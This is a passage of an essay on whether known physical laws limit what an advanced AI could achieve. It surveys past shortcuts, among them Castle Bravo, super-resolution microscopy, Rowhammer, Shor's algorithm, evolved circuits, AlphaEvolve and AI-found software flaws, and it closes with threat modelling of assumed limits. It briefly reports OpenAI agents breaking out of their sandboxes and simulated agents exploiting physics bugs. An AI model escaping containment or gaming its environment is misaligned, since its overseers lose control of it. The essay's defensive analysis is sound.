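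This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the first light from the destruction. For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. Suppose catastrophes destroy regions of space at random, once every τ years on average. A region then survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If habitable planets form at a rate f(t), the share of observers whose planet formed at time t is proportional to

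f(t) e^(−t/τ)

The smaller τ is, the more likely observers are to find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed this late would be below 0.1 per cent. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such events happen at most about once in a billion years.

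Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date of Earth's formation is not evidence about the rate of most catastrophes. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so if asteroids destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that forms early. The formula works only for events that also prevent later planets from forming. Vacuum decay seems to be such an event, so the bound still holds for the case most important to Tegmark and Bostrom's argument.

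Kent's other objection is more serious. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that nature causes dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, and so put the annual risk from accelerators below 10^-12. Kent points out that the factor is only about ten under Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, which would raise the upper limit on the risk to 10^-10 a year even if the rest of the calculation is right.

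Tegmark and Bostrom say their bound doesn't generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as those caused by engineered microorganisms. It extends to particle accelerators only because cosmic rays cause equivalent collisions.

### Colder and more orderly than nature

Most of nature's extremes are hot, dense or violent, and laboratories usually fall far short of them. Some neutron stars, for example, have magnetic fields of around 10^11 tesla, while the strongest fields people have made indoors are around 1,000 tesla and last for microseconds.

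Hot collisions are a poor test of what could exist in the cold. Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet in a heavy-ion collision to making an ice cube in a furnace, since strange matter would hold together only at much lower temperatures. This makes the LHC unlikely to produce strangelets. But cosmic-ray collisions are hot too, so they provide little evidence about whether a gentler method could assemble strange matter, although nobody has suggested one.

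Laboratories have reached far lower temperatures than any known in nature. The microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 K. *The Coldest Cubic Meter in the Known Universe* (Ouellet, 2014) lists only one natural place known to be colder, the Boomerang Nebula, where expanding gas has cooled to about 1 K and possibly 0.3 K. Physicists have since cooled CUORE, a detector in Italy weighing about three quarters of a tonne, to 0.008 K (*The CUORE cryostat*, 2019). In 2021 a German team slowed the atoms in a small cloud of rubidium to speeds equivalent to a temperature of 38 trillionths of a degree above absolute zero.

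Chance would not cool a cubic metre to 0.01 K anywhere in the observable universe. Ouellet roughly estimated how far random variation could lower the average energy of the background radiation in one cubic metre. The observable universe contains about 10^80 cubic metres, and the coldest of them should be only about 0.0016 K below the average. A refrigerator reaches 0.01 K by pumping heat out step by step. Ouellet does allow that another planet might have a slightly colder version of CUORE.

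When somebody worries about an ultracold experiment, physicists can't answer that nature has already done it. Critics of the LHC raised such a worry in 2008, when they suggested that its liquid helium might explode in a "Bose-nova". Researchers had produced a Bose-nova in 2001 by using a magnetic field to make the atoms of an ultracold rubidium gas attract each other. The gas collapsed and threw out a burst of atoms.

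In *There is no explosion risk associated with superfluid Helium*, Fairbairn and McElrath (2008) used known physics to explain why liquid helium would not explode in this way. A magnetic field can make rubidium atoms attract each other because it shifts their energies in a suitable way. It can't do this to helium-4, which has no unpaired electrons and no nuclear spin. Nuclear fusion couldn't cause an explosion either. Two helium nuclei have no reaction that releases energy, and three fuse into carbon only in conditions like those in the cores of old stars. Physicists had also used liquid helium for a century without such an explosion.

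The LHC did have a serious helium accident that same month. A faulty electrical connection vaporised some of the liquid helium, and the pressure pushed heavy magnets out of place. Neither evidence from cosmic rays nor nuclear physics could have ruled out an ordinary engineering fault like this.

Cold matter has little energy of its own, and Carroll's argument applies to it, so physicists can often check such states by calculating what stored energy they could release. Precisely ordered devices are harder to check this way. Nature has never made a microchip, as far as anyone knows, and knowing the physics of silicon is not enough to work out what programs a chip could run.

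### Evolution as a limited search

Living things are highly ordered, so evolution has tested some arrangements of matter that cosmic rays and stars have not. Microbes produce around 10^30 new cells a year, or roughly 10^39 to 10^40 since life began. If each new cell counts as one trial, a blind search of that size could test every combination of about 130 yes-or-no choices, compared with 78 for a large data centre running for a year.

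But almost every cell is a near copy of its parent, and evolution can't select for half of a machine that is useless without the other half. It is also limited to the materials organisms encounter. Only a handful of known natural compounds contain a carbon-fluorine bond, although roughly a fifth of modern medicines contain fluorine.

Some of the untried chemistry is very close to what organisms already do. No known organism joins carbon to silicon. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at the California Institute of Technology found that a protein from a hot-spring bacterium could weakly catalyze the reaction if given the right ingredients. Three mutations made the protein about 15 times as productive as the best catalysts chemists had designed. The bacterium presumably never evolved those mutations because they would have given it no advantage.

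Evolution also doesn't select for destructiveness itself. A pathogen that killed all its hosts would usually die out with them, so the absence of one is weak evidence that nobody could make one. There is stronger evidence against Nielsen's self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere. An organism that could eat everything would have had a huge advantage, at least for a while, yet none has appeared in about four billion years.

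That is some evidence against a replicator a few viable steps away from existing life. It is much weaker evidence against one that needs a leap, such as mirror life, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. The selection effect weakens the evidence further, because nobody would be here if such an organism had taken over. Tegmark and Bostrom could look at other planets and stars for evidence about black holes, but biologists know of only one biosphere.

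### The natural reactor at Oklo

People can also wrongly assume that nature has never made something. A natural nuclear reactor ran at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, although a reactor, with its enriched fuel and carefully arranged parts, seems clearly to be an invention. In 1972 French scientists investigated uranium from the Oklo mine that contained slightly too little uranium-235. The normal share is 0.72 per cent, but according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), some ore from the mine had only 0.29 per cent. The missing uranium had undergone fission in the natural reactor.

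Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so natural uranium once contained more of it, 3 to 4 per cent, which is roughly the level in the fuel of modern power stations. In the natural reactors, water in the rock slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split nuclei. When the heat drove the water out, the reaction stopped until the rock had cooled and water returned. *Fundamental constants* (2024) counts sixteen of these reactors and gives an estimated power of 10 to 50 kilowatts. The chemist Paul Kuroda had shown in 1956 that rich uranium deposits could sustain a chain reaction. *Direct Test of the Time-Independence of Fundamental Nuclear Constants* repeats the remark that reactor designers had unknowingly imitated nature.

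Natural uranium deposits can no longer sustain a chain reaction, because too little uranium-235 is left. Someone who searched today's Earth for working natural reactors would find none, and would be wrong to conclude that only people can build reactors.

The natural reactor at Oklo did not explode like a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched to about 80 per cent and brought it together in about a thousandth of a second, and no known natural process does either. A physicist in 1939 could have said correctly that neutrons had been striking uranium in the Earth's crust for billions of years without making it explode like a bomb, but people still built a bomb six years later.

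### Which regions natural evidence clears

The evidence is strongest for collisions between single particles at energies up to and somewhat beyond the LHC's. A superintelligence with a moderately larger collider would mostly repeat collisions that cosmic rays have already caused in white dwarfs. But we could see the effects of those collisions in the stars only if they spread or built up. A collision could produce a strange new particle that vanished in a billionth of a second, and the star would look no different.

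Shortcuts that leave no lasting trace are much harder to rule out than ones that would cause a catastrophe. A better catalyst could have formed by chance in a hot spring many times and left nothing to find. We can learn even less from nature about flaws in software or encryption, which did not exist until people made them.

Natural uranium ore provides a partial test of whether there is an easy way to enrich uranium. Rock and water have acted on uranium for billions of years, yet routine measurements show that the share of uranium-235 is almost the same everywhere except Oklo. This is good evidence against any easy method that would work unaided in the ground, but almost no evidence against one that needs a laser of exactly the right colour or a membrane not found in rock.

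## Where the shortcuts found so far turned out to lie

People have got past many limits that experts believed in. For each one, we can ask what the experts believed, which part of it was wrong, and whether that part was a law of nature. If laws often turned out to be false, Carroll's argument that known physics leaves little room would look weak. If most of the limits were only assumed, it would be better to look for the next shortcut among today's assumptions than among today's laws.

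### Castle Bravo

The United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Nielsen, the bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. According to *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history drawn from the test's records, about 665 islanders received too much radiation.

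The bomb's fuel contained lithium. A neutron can split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers' model left out the reactions of the rest, which was lithium-7. But fusion produces very fast neutrons, which can also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, so the bomb held far more usable fuel than its designers thought. Nielsen's explanation, that lithium-7 turned into tritium, is better than the one in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), that lithium-7 lost a neutron and became lithium-6. That reaction also happens, but it needs faster neutrons and is less common.

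The explosion broke no physical law. Conservation of energy would have given the designers a correct upper limit if they had counted all the lithium as fuel. They made the same mistake with Castle Romeo, a second bomb in the series, which released 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield.

An estimate that assumes the worst about each unknown is much harder to overturn than one that leaves the unknowns out. The designers of Castle Bravo treated a reaction they hadn't measured properly as if it were negligible. Physicists of the same generation got a more important calculation right in 1946, when they concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They didn't know how fast nitrogen nuclei would react, so they assumed a rate about as high as possible and found that the reaction would still lose energy faster than it produced it.

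### Seeing past the diffraction limit

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope can't separate two points that are closer together than about

d = λ/(2NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With green light of 500 nanometres and an excellent lens (NA = 1.4), d is about 180 nanometres. Most viruses are smaller than that. For more than a century, most microscopists regarded this as the end of the matter for visible light and ordinary lenses.

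Abbe's limit follows from the wave nature of light, and light still behaves that way. It blurs two molecules together, however, only if both send out light at the same time. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way to keep most of them dark. One laser beam makes fluorescent molecules in a small spot ready to glow. A second, ring-shaped beam then forces the molecules around the edge of the spot to give up their energy at a different wavelength, which a filter removes. Only those in the middle still glow normally, and the resolution becomes roughly

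d = λ/(2NA√(1 + I/I_s))

Here I is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam and I_s is the intensity at which it starts to switch molecules off effectively. If I is 99 times I_s, the square root is 10, and d falls from 180 to 18 nanometres. Both beams obey Abbe's limit throughout. The formula sets no minimum for d, but intense light eventually destroys the dye.

In 2006, Eric Betzig and his colleagues instead made the molecules light up a few at a time, so that each one appeared as a separate blur. A computer can locate the centre of a blur with an error much smaller than the blur's width. The error is about s/√N, where s is the blur's standard deviation and N is the number of photons collected. For s = 100 nanometres and 400 photons, the error is about 5 nanometres. The centres from thousands of pictures are then combined into a sharp image.

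Abbe's limit also assumed a lens many wavelengths from the sample. Edward Synge pointed out in 1928 that a tiny opening held within a few nanometres of the sample could show finer detail. Engineers took more than fifty years to make this work. The limit therefore had at least two exceptions, and known physics allowed both long before anyone used them.

### Shor's algorithm and Rowhammer

Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but people believe it is because progress on ordinary computers has been slow. By 2020, the largest number of the type used in encryption that anyone had factored had 829 bits, while common keys have 2,048. Many computer scientists also assumed that an ordinary computer could simulate any other physical computer without an enormous slowdown, which would mean that a problem that was hard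 for an ordinary computer would be hard for any computer.

Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm gets the factors from the repeating pattern mentioned earlier. To factor 15, for instance, it can use the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Half the period is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can work with a superposition of many powers and use interference to find the period.

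Shor found a fast way to factor large numbers by dropping the assumption that computers would be classical. He used quantum mechanics as physicists had understood it since the 1920s, and no theorem ruled this out. Estimates of the hardware needed to run his method also depend on assumptions. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to under a million, mostly by improving the method.

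Rowhammer is a flaw in computer memory. An operating system guarantees that one program can't change another's data, but this depends on memory working as programmers imagine it, as a set of separate boxes that change only when a program writes to them. A real memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and manufacturers have packed the charges closer together over time. In 2014 Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory could flip bits in the rows next to it. They found the effect in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google showed that a program could use it to take control of a computer.

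The operating system's rules were correct for the memory they described, but the memory in the machine was slightly different, so a programmer could not have found a mistake by reading the software. Manufacturers added defences to later chips, but researchers have repeatedly got around them.

### Laws that survived

Conservation of energy has looked false more than once. In the 1910s and 1920s, physicists found that electrons from radioactive beta decay came out with a range of energies, although each decay should have released the same amount. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy was conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying away the difference, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Energy had been conserved, and the mistake was assuming that the detectors had caught everything the decay released.

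In September 2011 a team in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had covered 730 kilometres about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The result was six standard deviations from the expected value, but the main cause was a badly connected optical cable in the timing system.

Nick Herbert proposed a way to send signals faster than light with pairs of entangled particles. The sender would choose how to measure one particle, and the receiver would make many copies of the other and use them to work out the sender's choice. This assumed that a device could copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. In 1982 William Wootters, Wojciech Zurek and Dennis Dieks proved that quantum mechanics doesn't allow such copying, which ruled out Herbert's scheme and established another physical limit.

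Some accepted laws have turned out to be wrong, though. Until 1956 nearly all physicists believed that the mirror image of any physical process could also occur. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested this for the weak force, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu's team found that cobalt nuclei violated the rule. No useful shortcut came of this. Chemists' belief that one element can never turn into another was a more consequential error, because such changes can release nuclear energy. Both rules had passed every test, but people had assumed they also held in conditions where nobody had tested them. Carroll argues that physicists have now tested the conditions relevant to everyday technology, so another such error should be much less likely there.

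### A circuit that used physics its designer left out

Machines have been finding surprising shortcuts since the 1990s. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that would tell a tone of 1,000 hertz from one of 10,000. Thompson gave the search 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock, the regular pulse that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step. Without a clock, the task was hard because the cells switch in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

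The program began with 50 random designs. It loaded each one onto the real chip, scored how differently the chip responded to the two tones, and made the next generation by combining and changing the best designs. After about 5,000 generations it had a circuit that worked almost perfectly. Some of the circuit's cells had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. These cells probably influenced the others through the power supply or through stray electric fields.

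The circuit's settings took up 1,800 bits, so there were 2^1,800 possible designs. The search tested about 250,000 of them, roughly as many as a blind search would need to get just 18 bits right. The evolving search succeeded because designs that partly worked scored better than those that didn't work at all.

Designers normally treat a logic cell as either on or off and ignore everything in between. The evolved circuit depended on this in-between behavior, which made it fragile. It worked only over a temperature range of about 10°C, and it did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. In a later experiment at Sussex, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits was a radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer and output those instead of generating its own.

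### Exploiting simulated physics

Searches inside a simulation find a different kind of shortcut, which exploits errors in the simulated physics. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated swimming and walking creatures in 1994, warned that the creatures would find and exploit any error that let them gain energy from nowhere, even a rounding error. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Some hiders learned to push the ramps out through the walls so the seekers could not use them. Some seekers learned to run a ramp into a wall at an angle that threw them into the air.

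A creature in Sims's program broke conservation of energy by gaining energy from nothing. This was possible only because the program calculated motion in small steps and made an error at each one. Such tricks do not work in the physical world unless physics is itself an approximate program.

### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by search

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in a physics journal in 2025) describes a much larger search. A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure this by comparing laser beams in two arms, each four kilometres long.

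Light disturbs the measurement in two ways. Photons arrive at random, which makes the reading uncertain, and they also push on the mirrors. A brighter laser reduces the first kind of noise but increases the second. If the two are independent, the best compromise gives a minimum called the standard quantum limit. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* explains that an arrangement that correlates them can go below this limit, because one then partly cancels the other. Physicists have known this since 1981, and in 2023 LIGO went below the limit over part of its frequency range without violating the uncertainty principle.

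Good arrangements are hard to find because even ten mirrors and beam splitters can be laid out in more than 100 million ways. Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters in which every part could be anything from fully transparent to almost fully reflecting. Making a part transparent removes it from the design, so the program could move between layouts through small changes and score each change, instead of trying the layouts one at a time. The smallest grid had up to 187 adjustable numbers and the largest 463. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

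The program found at least 50 designs (the paper says 50 in some places and 59 in others) that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even after Krenn and colleagues had tuned Voyager for each purpose. The largest improvements in sensitivity at any frequency ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times. For signals from neutron stars that have just merged, sensitivity rose by an average factor of 4.1. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times as much space, so it should record about 69 times as many events.

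Nobody has built any of the designs, and the gains are smaller for a detector that someone might build. To make the neutron-star design simple enough to understand, Krenn and colleagues gave up a factor of two in sensitivity, which would reduce the gain in events from about 69 to about 9. They later discovered that random motion in the mirror coatings would make several simplified designs far too noisy. They fixed this by searching again with a minimum light path of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The design for general use still needs better coatings to reach its full advantage at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other sources of noise that the model leaves out, including ground vibration and the suspension of the mirrors.

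The search also produced designs that scored well without being good detectors. It calculated each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, it produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and poor in between. The agents in the hide-and-seek game had similarly exploited gaps in their simulated physics.

One successful design sent the light round an extra ring three kilometres long before it reached the detector. According to Quanta Magazine, the team took months to understand why this helped, and the design probably used a theory that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. This is good evidence that people leave useful ideas in their own literature unexplored, but weaker evidence that a machine can find ideas people would never have had.

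### Forty-eight multiplications

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square tables of numbers) the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 matrices, so Strassen's method can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this the first improvement on 49 for general number systems in more than half a century. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model changes some of the better ones and a separate evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The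 language model can therefore make any number of bad suggestions without making the final answer wrong.

Nobody had proved that 49 multiplications was the minimum; it was only a long-standing record. The 48-multiplication method first used complex numbers, which some people might not have thought to try on ordinary matrices. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version that didn't need them.

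The gain is small. If a computer applies the method repeatedly to blocks within blocks, the number of multiplications for an N × N matrix grows as N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, that saves about 12 per cent of the multiplications. Mathematicians had known for decades of methods with much lower exponents, but these are impractical because they are faster only for gigantic matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports an improvement on these too. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for better bounds, and each version ran for about five hours on a single GPU. The researchers then checked the result in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

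Any method still has to produce N² numbers, so the exponent can't fall below 2. Nobody knows how close to 2 it can get.

### The gluon result of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a result that seemed to overturn a textbook calculation about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a number called its amplitude. Gluons can spin in two ways relative to their motion, called plus and minus. In the simplest approximation, which leaves out quantum loops, textbooks give an amplitude of zero for any collision with one minus gluon and three or more plus gluons.

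The standard proof works by counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector. Every term in the calculation multiplies each of these vectors by another vector, and the term is zero if any of those products is zero. Physicists can choose the polarisation vectors to be perpendicular to one another, so a term can be nonzero only if each of them is multiplied by a momentum. But the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta for n polarisation vectors, so every term vanishes.

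In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out that the choice of vectors involves dividing by a quantity that measures how far out of line the gluons are with one another. When the gluons line up in a particular way, called half-collinear, that quantity is zero, so the proof fails. They calculated the amplitude for this case and found that it isn't zero.

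The exception doesn't occur in our universe. In the half-collinear arrangement, one measure of alignment is zero and another is not. With ordinary momenta in ordinary spacetime, which has three dimensions of space and one of time, if one measure is zero, so is the other. They can differ only if momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of space and two of time, a setting physicists sometimes use as a mathematical tool. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) confirms that these amplitudes are exactly zero in ordinary spacetime. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), says that the interaction can arise "under specific conditions" but doesn't mention that they are unphysical.

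The mathematics seems sound. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) still gives zero in the main text and mentions the exception in a footnote. Miller is not fully independent, though, because he is writing another paper with Guevara. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) also accepts the result, and notes that others had already conjectured such an exception.

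The AI's contribution was real but smaller than the headlines suggested. Human physicists chose the problem and worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the formula for six had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas and guessed a general one, which holds in a special region where the essential part of the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0. Another OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours producing a proof, and the physicists checked the formula with a standard method. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) stresses that humans knew where to look, and that this knowledge goes back to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the gluon preprint also cites Witten on this point.

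### Mathematics and software in 2026

Mathematicians tried to test AI more fairly in early 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had not published. OpenAI claimed to have solved six, and later accepted that one of its answers was probably wrong. Anthropic notes that an OpenAI model had apparently solved some of the problems before the set came out. It also notes that at least one prompt suggested a particular technique, and a hint like that can remove most of the search for a solution.

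By October the claims were much larger, and included AI proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If these proofs hold up, they remove a limit that everybody knew was unproved. AI can also strengthen limits, as it did by proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

In software, the shortcuts lay in serious flaws in old, heavily tested code, which people had believed had few left. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without revealing it. At first, outsiders could check only a small part of this because Anthropic kept most details secret until programmers had repaired the flaws. But the OpenAI agents that broke out of their sandboxes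 later that year left little doubt that such systems can find and use real flaws.

Reports of flaws from weaker AI systems are often worthless. The maintainers of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying rewards for flaw reports in January 2026 after receiving many plausible AI-written ones about flaws that didn't exist. A system can avoid this problem by running the program and showing that it fails. Such a test can take only seconds, which is probably the main reason machines have found so many more shortcuts in software than in physics.

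### Is there a pattern?

In all of these successes, well-tested laws of nature held under the conditions where people had tested them. The table shows what failed instead, and whether anyone had noticed the weakness before.

| Limit | Assumption that failed | Had anyone noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of Castle Bravo | Only lithium-6 acts as fuel | The designers knew lithium-7 was there but left it out |
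| Resolution of light microscopes | Everything in the spot glows at once | Hardly anyone before the 1990s |
| Difficulty of factoring | All computers are classical | Some physicists from the early 1980s |
| Separation of programs in memory | Reading one row leaves its neighbours alone | Chip makers knew of exceptions |
| Quantum noise in detectors | The two kinds of noise are independent | Yes, since 1981 |
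| 49 multiplications | The best known method is the best possible | Everyone knew this was unproved |
| Zero gluon amplitudes | The gluons are not specially aligned | Some specialists had conjectured an exception |

With the microscope, the shortcut lay in an assumption that nobody had stated. In most of the other cases, somebody had stated the assumption, or at least knew about it, but other people left it out when they repeated the result in a shorter form, such as "these amplitudes are zero" or "programs can't change each other's memory".

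Several of the shortcuts also lay where a model differed from the thing it described. With Castle Bravo, Rowhammer and Thompson's circuit, the real object could do something that the model left out. In the hide-and-seek game, the model allowed something that real objects can't do. Only the first kind of difference gives a shortcut in the physical world, and a search that runs entirely inside a simulation can't find it. Matrix multiplication doesn't fit this pattern, because the mathematics isn't a model of a physical object.

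### How much of the pattern is selection?

These cases are famous because someone found a shortcut. For machine search, we can sometimes count the failures as well. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, when tried on more than 50 open mathematical problems, matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. That rate is impressive, but people had chosen problems on which a computer could score partial progress. Nobody has a similar count for human attempts to get past physical limits.

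The rule that assumptions fail and laws survive could also be true by definition, because when a limit falls, people tend to say it was only an assumption. A chemist in 1890 would have called the permanence of the elements a law, so the rule would have failed for the discovery that led to nuclear weapons. A proper test would require labeling today's limits in advance and waiting to see which ones fall. Conservation of energy does well by this standard, because physicists already called it a law in the 1850s and it has survived every discovery since. The ban on faster-than-light signals has lasted for more than a century.

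The machine cases are even weaker evidence about physical laws. Krenn and colleagues say their approach needs a huge number of possible designs, a clear goal, and a reliable and fairly fast simulator. Their simulator contained only known physics, so the search could not have discovered a new law. Neither could AlphaEvolve, because it worked on pure mathematics. Only the Sussex searches tested their designs on real hardware, where an unknown physical effect could in principle have shown up, but they found only stray signals and a radio.

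The record is therefore much better evidence that known laws have many unused consequences than that the laws themselves will not be overturned. Carroll's argument from particle experiments is stronger evidence for the second claim than any list of inventions.

Machine search has also mostly produced smaller gains than people have. People developed the new microscopes, which improved resolution by a factor of ten or more, and Shor's algorithm, which would turn a hopeless calculation into one that takes days. AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication in 49, and the detector designs found by machine search gained a factor of two to five on paper. Software flaws are the main exception so far, since one flaw can get an attacker past a defence completely, and the October proofs may become another. Machine search has improved so quickly that this comparison could soon be out of date, but for now its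 largest confirmed successes are in systems that people built, where a computer can check each attempt almost at once.

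## Searching for dangerous shortcuts in advance

Most of the limits that people have got past rested on an assumption that somebody already knew about, so defenders could search for such assumptions deliberately. They can't examine everything, but they could start with shortcuts that are findable, testable, executable and still open, because an agent with limited resources would reach those first.

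Security engineers already do something similar, called threat modelling, when they list the ways an attacker could get into a computer system. A version for physical and mathematical limits would have six steps:

1. List the limits that a defence relies on, each as a statement about what nobody can do.
2. Separate law-level limits from assumed ones.
3. Write down the assumptions behind each assumed limit, including any that seem too obvious to mention.
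4. Rank the assumptions by how cheaply someone could exploit a failure.
5. Test the ones at the top of the ranking.
6. Repair whatever fails or, if nobody can repair it, restrict something an attacker would need.

The ranking uses the resources an attacker would need because people can estimate these more often than they can judge how likely an unprecedented failure is. Someone with a cheap way to enrich uranium would still need uranium, for example, while someone with a fast way to break a cipher might need only a laptop. The ranking also puts first the routes open to an AI with little money or equipment. Resources can't be the only criterion, though, since a failure that could kill millions deserves attention even if exploiting it would take a lot of them.

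Law-level limits need only a quick check that the law covers the case. The Landauer limit doesn't cover reversible computers, for instance.

### A library's sealed diaries

Suppose a library has promised a novelist that nobody will read her diaries before 2060, and it stores scans of them with a cloud storage company. Its software encrypts the scans with a 256-bit key, then encrypts that key with RSA, a public-key method whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Only the archivist has the private key that reverses the RSA step. The library can keep its promise only if nobody can do any of the four things in the table, which puts the easiest to exploit at the top.

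| What nobody should be able to do | What this assumes | What an attacker needs if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the archivist's private key | She has left no backup elsewhere | Her email password |
| Guess the 256-bit key | The software picks keys at random | A laptop |
| Work out the private key from the public one | No large quantum computer and no fast ordinary method before 2060 | Probably a quantum computer larger than any yet built |
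| Read the scans without the 256-bit key | The cipher has no flaw that avoids trying every key | Unknown |

The last row combines a physical limit with an assumed one. Physics rules out trying every key. Even a quantum computer using Grover's method would need about 2^128 steps, or 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. But it is only an assumption that an attacker would have to search through the keys.

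The archivist searches her email and finds no backup. She then gives a student an encrypted dummy diary to break. The student discovers that the software makes each key from the time of day in seconds. The file's date leaves 86,400 possible times, so a laptop finds the key almost at once. A search that should have involved 256 unguided choices involves about 16. (In 1995 two students at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, found a mistake of this kind in Netscape, then the leading web browser.)

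The library can repair this by encrypting the scans again with a properly random key, and it can replace RSA with a method designed to resist quantum computers. But neither repair protects copies that people have already downloaded. The library could keep the volumes it hasn't yet scanned only on paper, in a locked room. An advance in mathematics wouldn't give anyone access to them, but the library would need a separate list for the lock and the staff.

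### Replacing ciphers before anyone can break them

Governments are making the same repair on a national scale. Shor's algorithm could break the public-key methods that protect websites, payments and software updates if it ran on a large enough quantum computer. Nobody has built such a machine, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once somebody does.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of when to act. Suppose information must stay secret for x years, replacing the cipher takes y years, and a capable quantum computer arrives in z years. Some of the information will leak if

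x + y > z

According to The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*, some companies, including Google, think such a computer could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. If the change takes 15 years (y) and the computer arrives in 10 (z), even a message that must stay secret for only a day will be unsafe during the last five years of the change.

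In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three cryptography standards meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which show who issued a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. Ciphers in which both sides share a key of at least 128 bits can mostly stay in use, since quantum computers threaten them much less.

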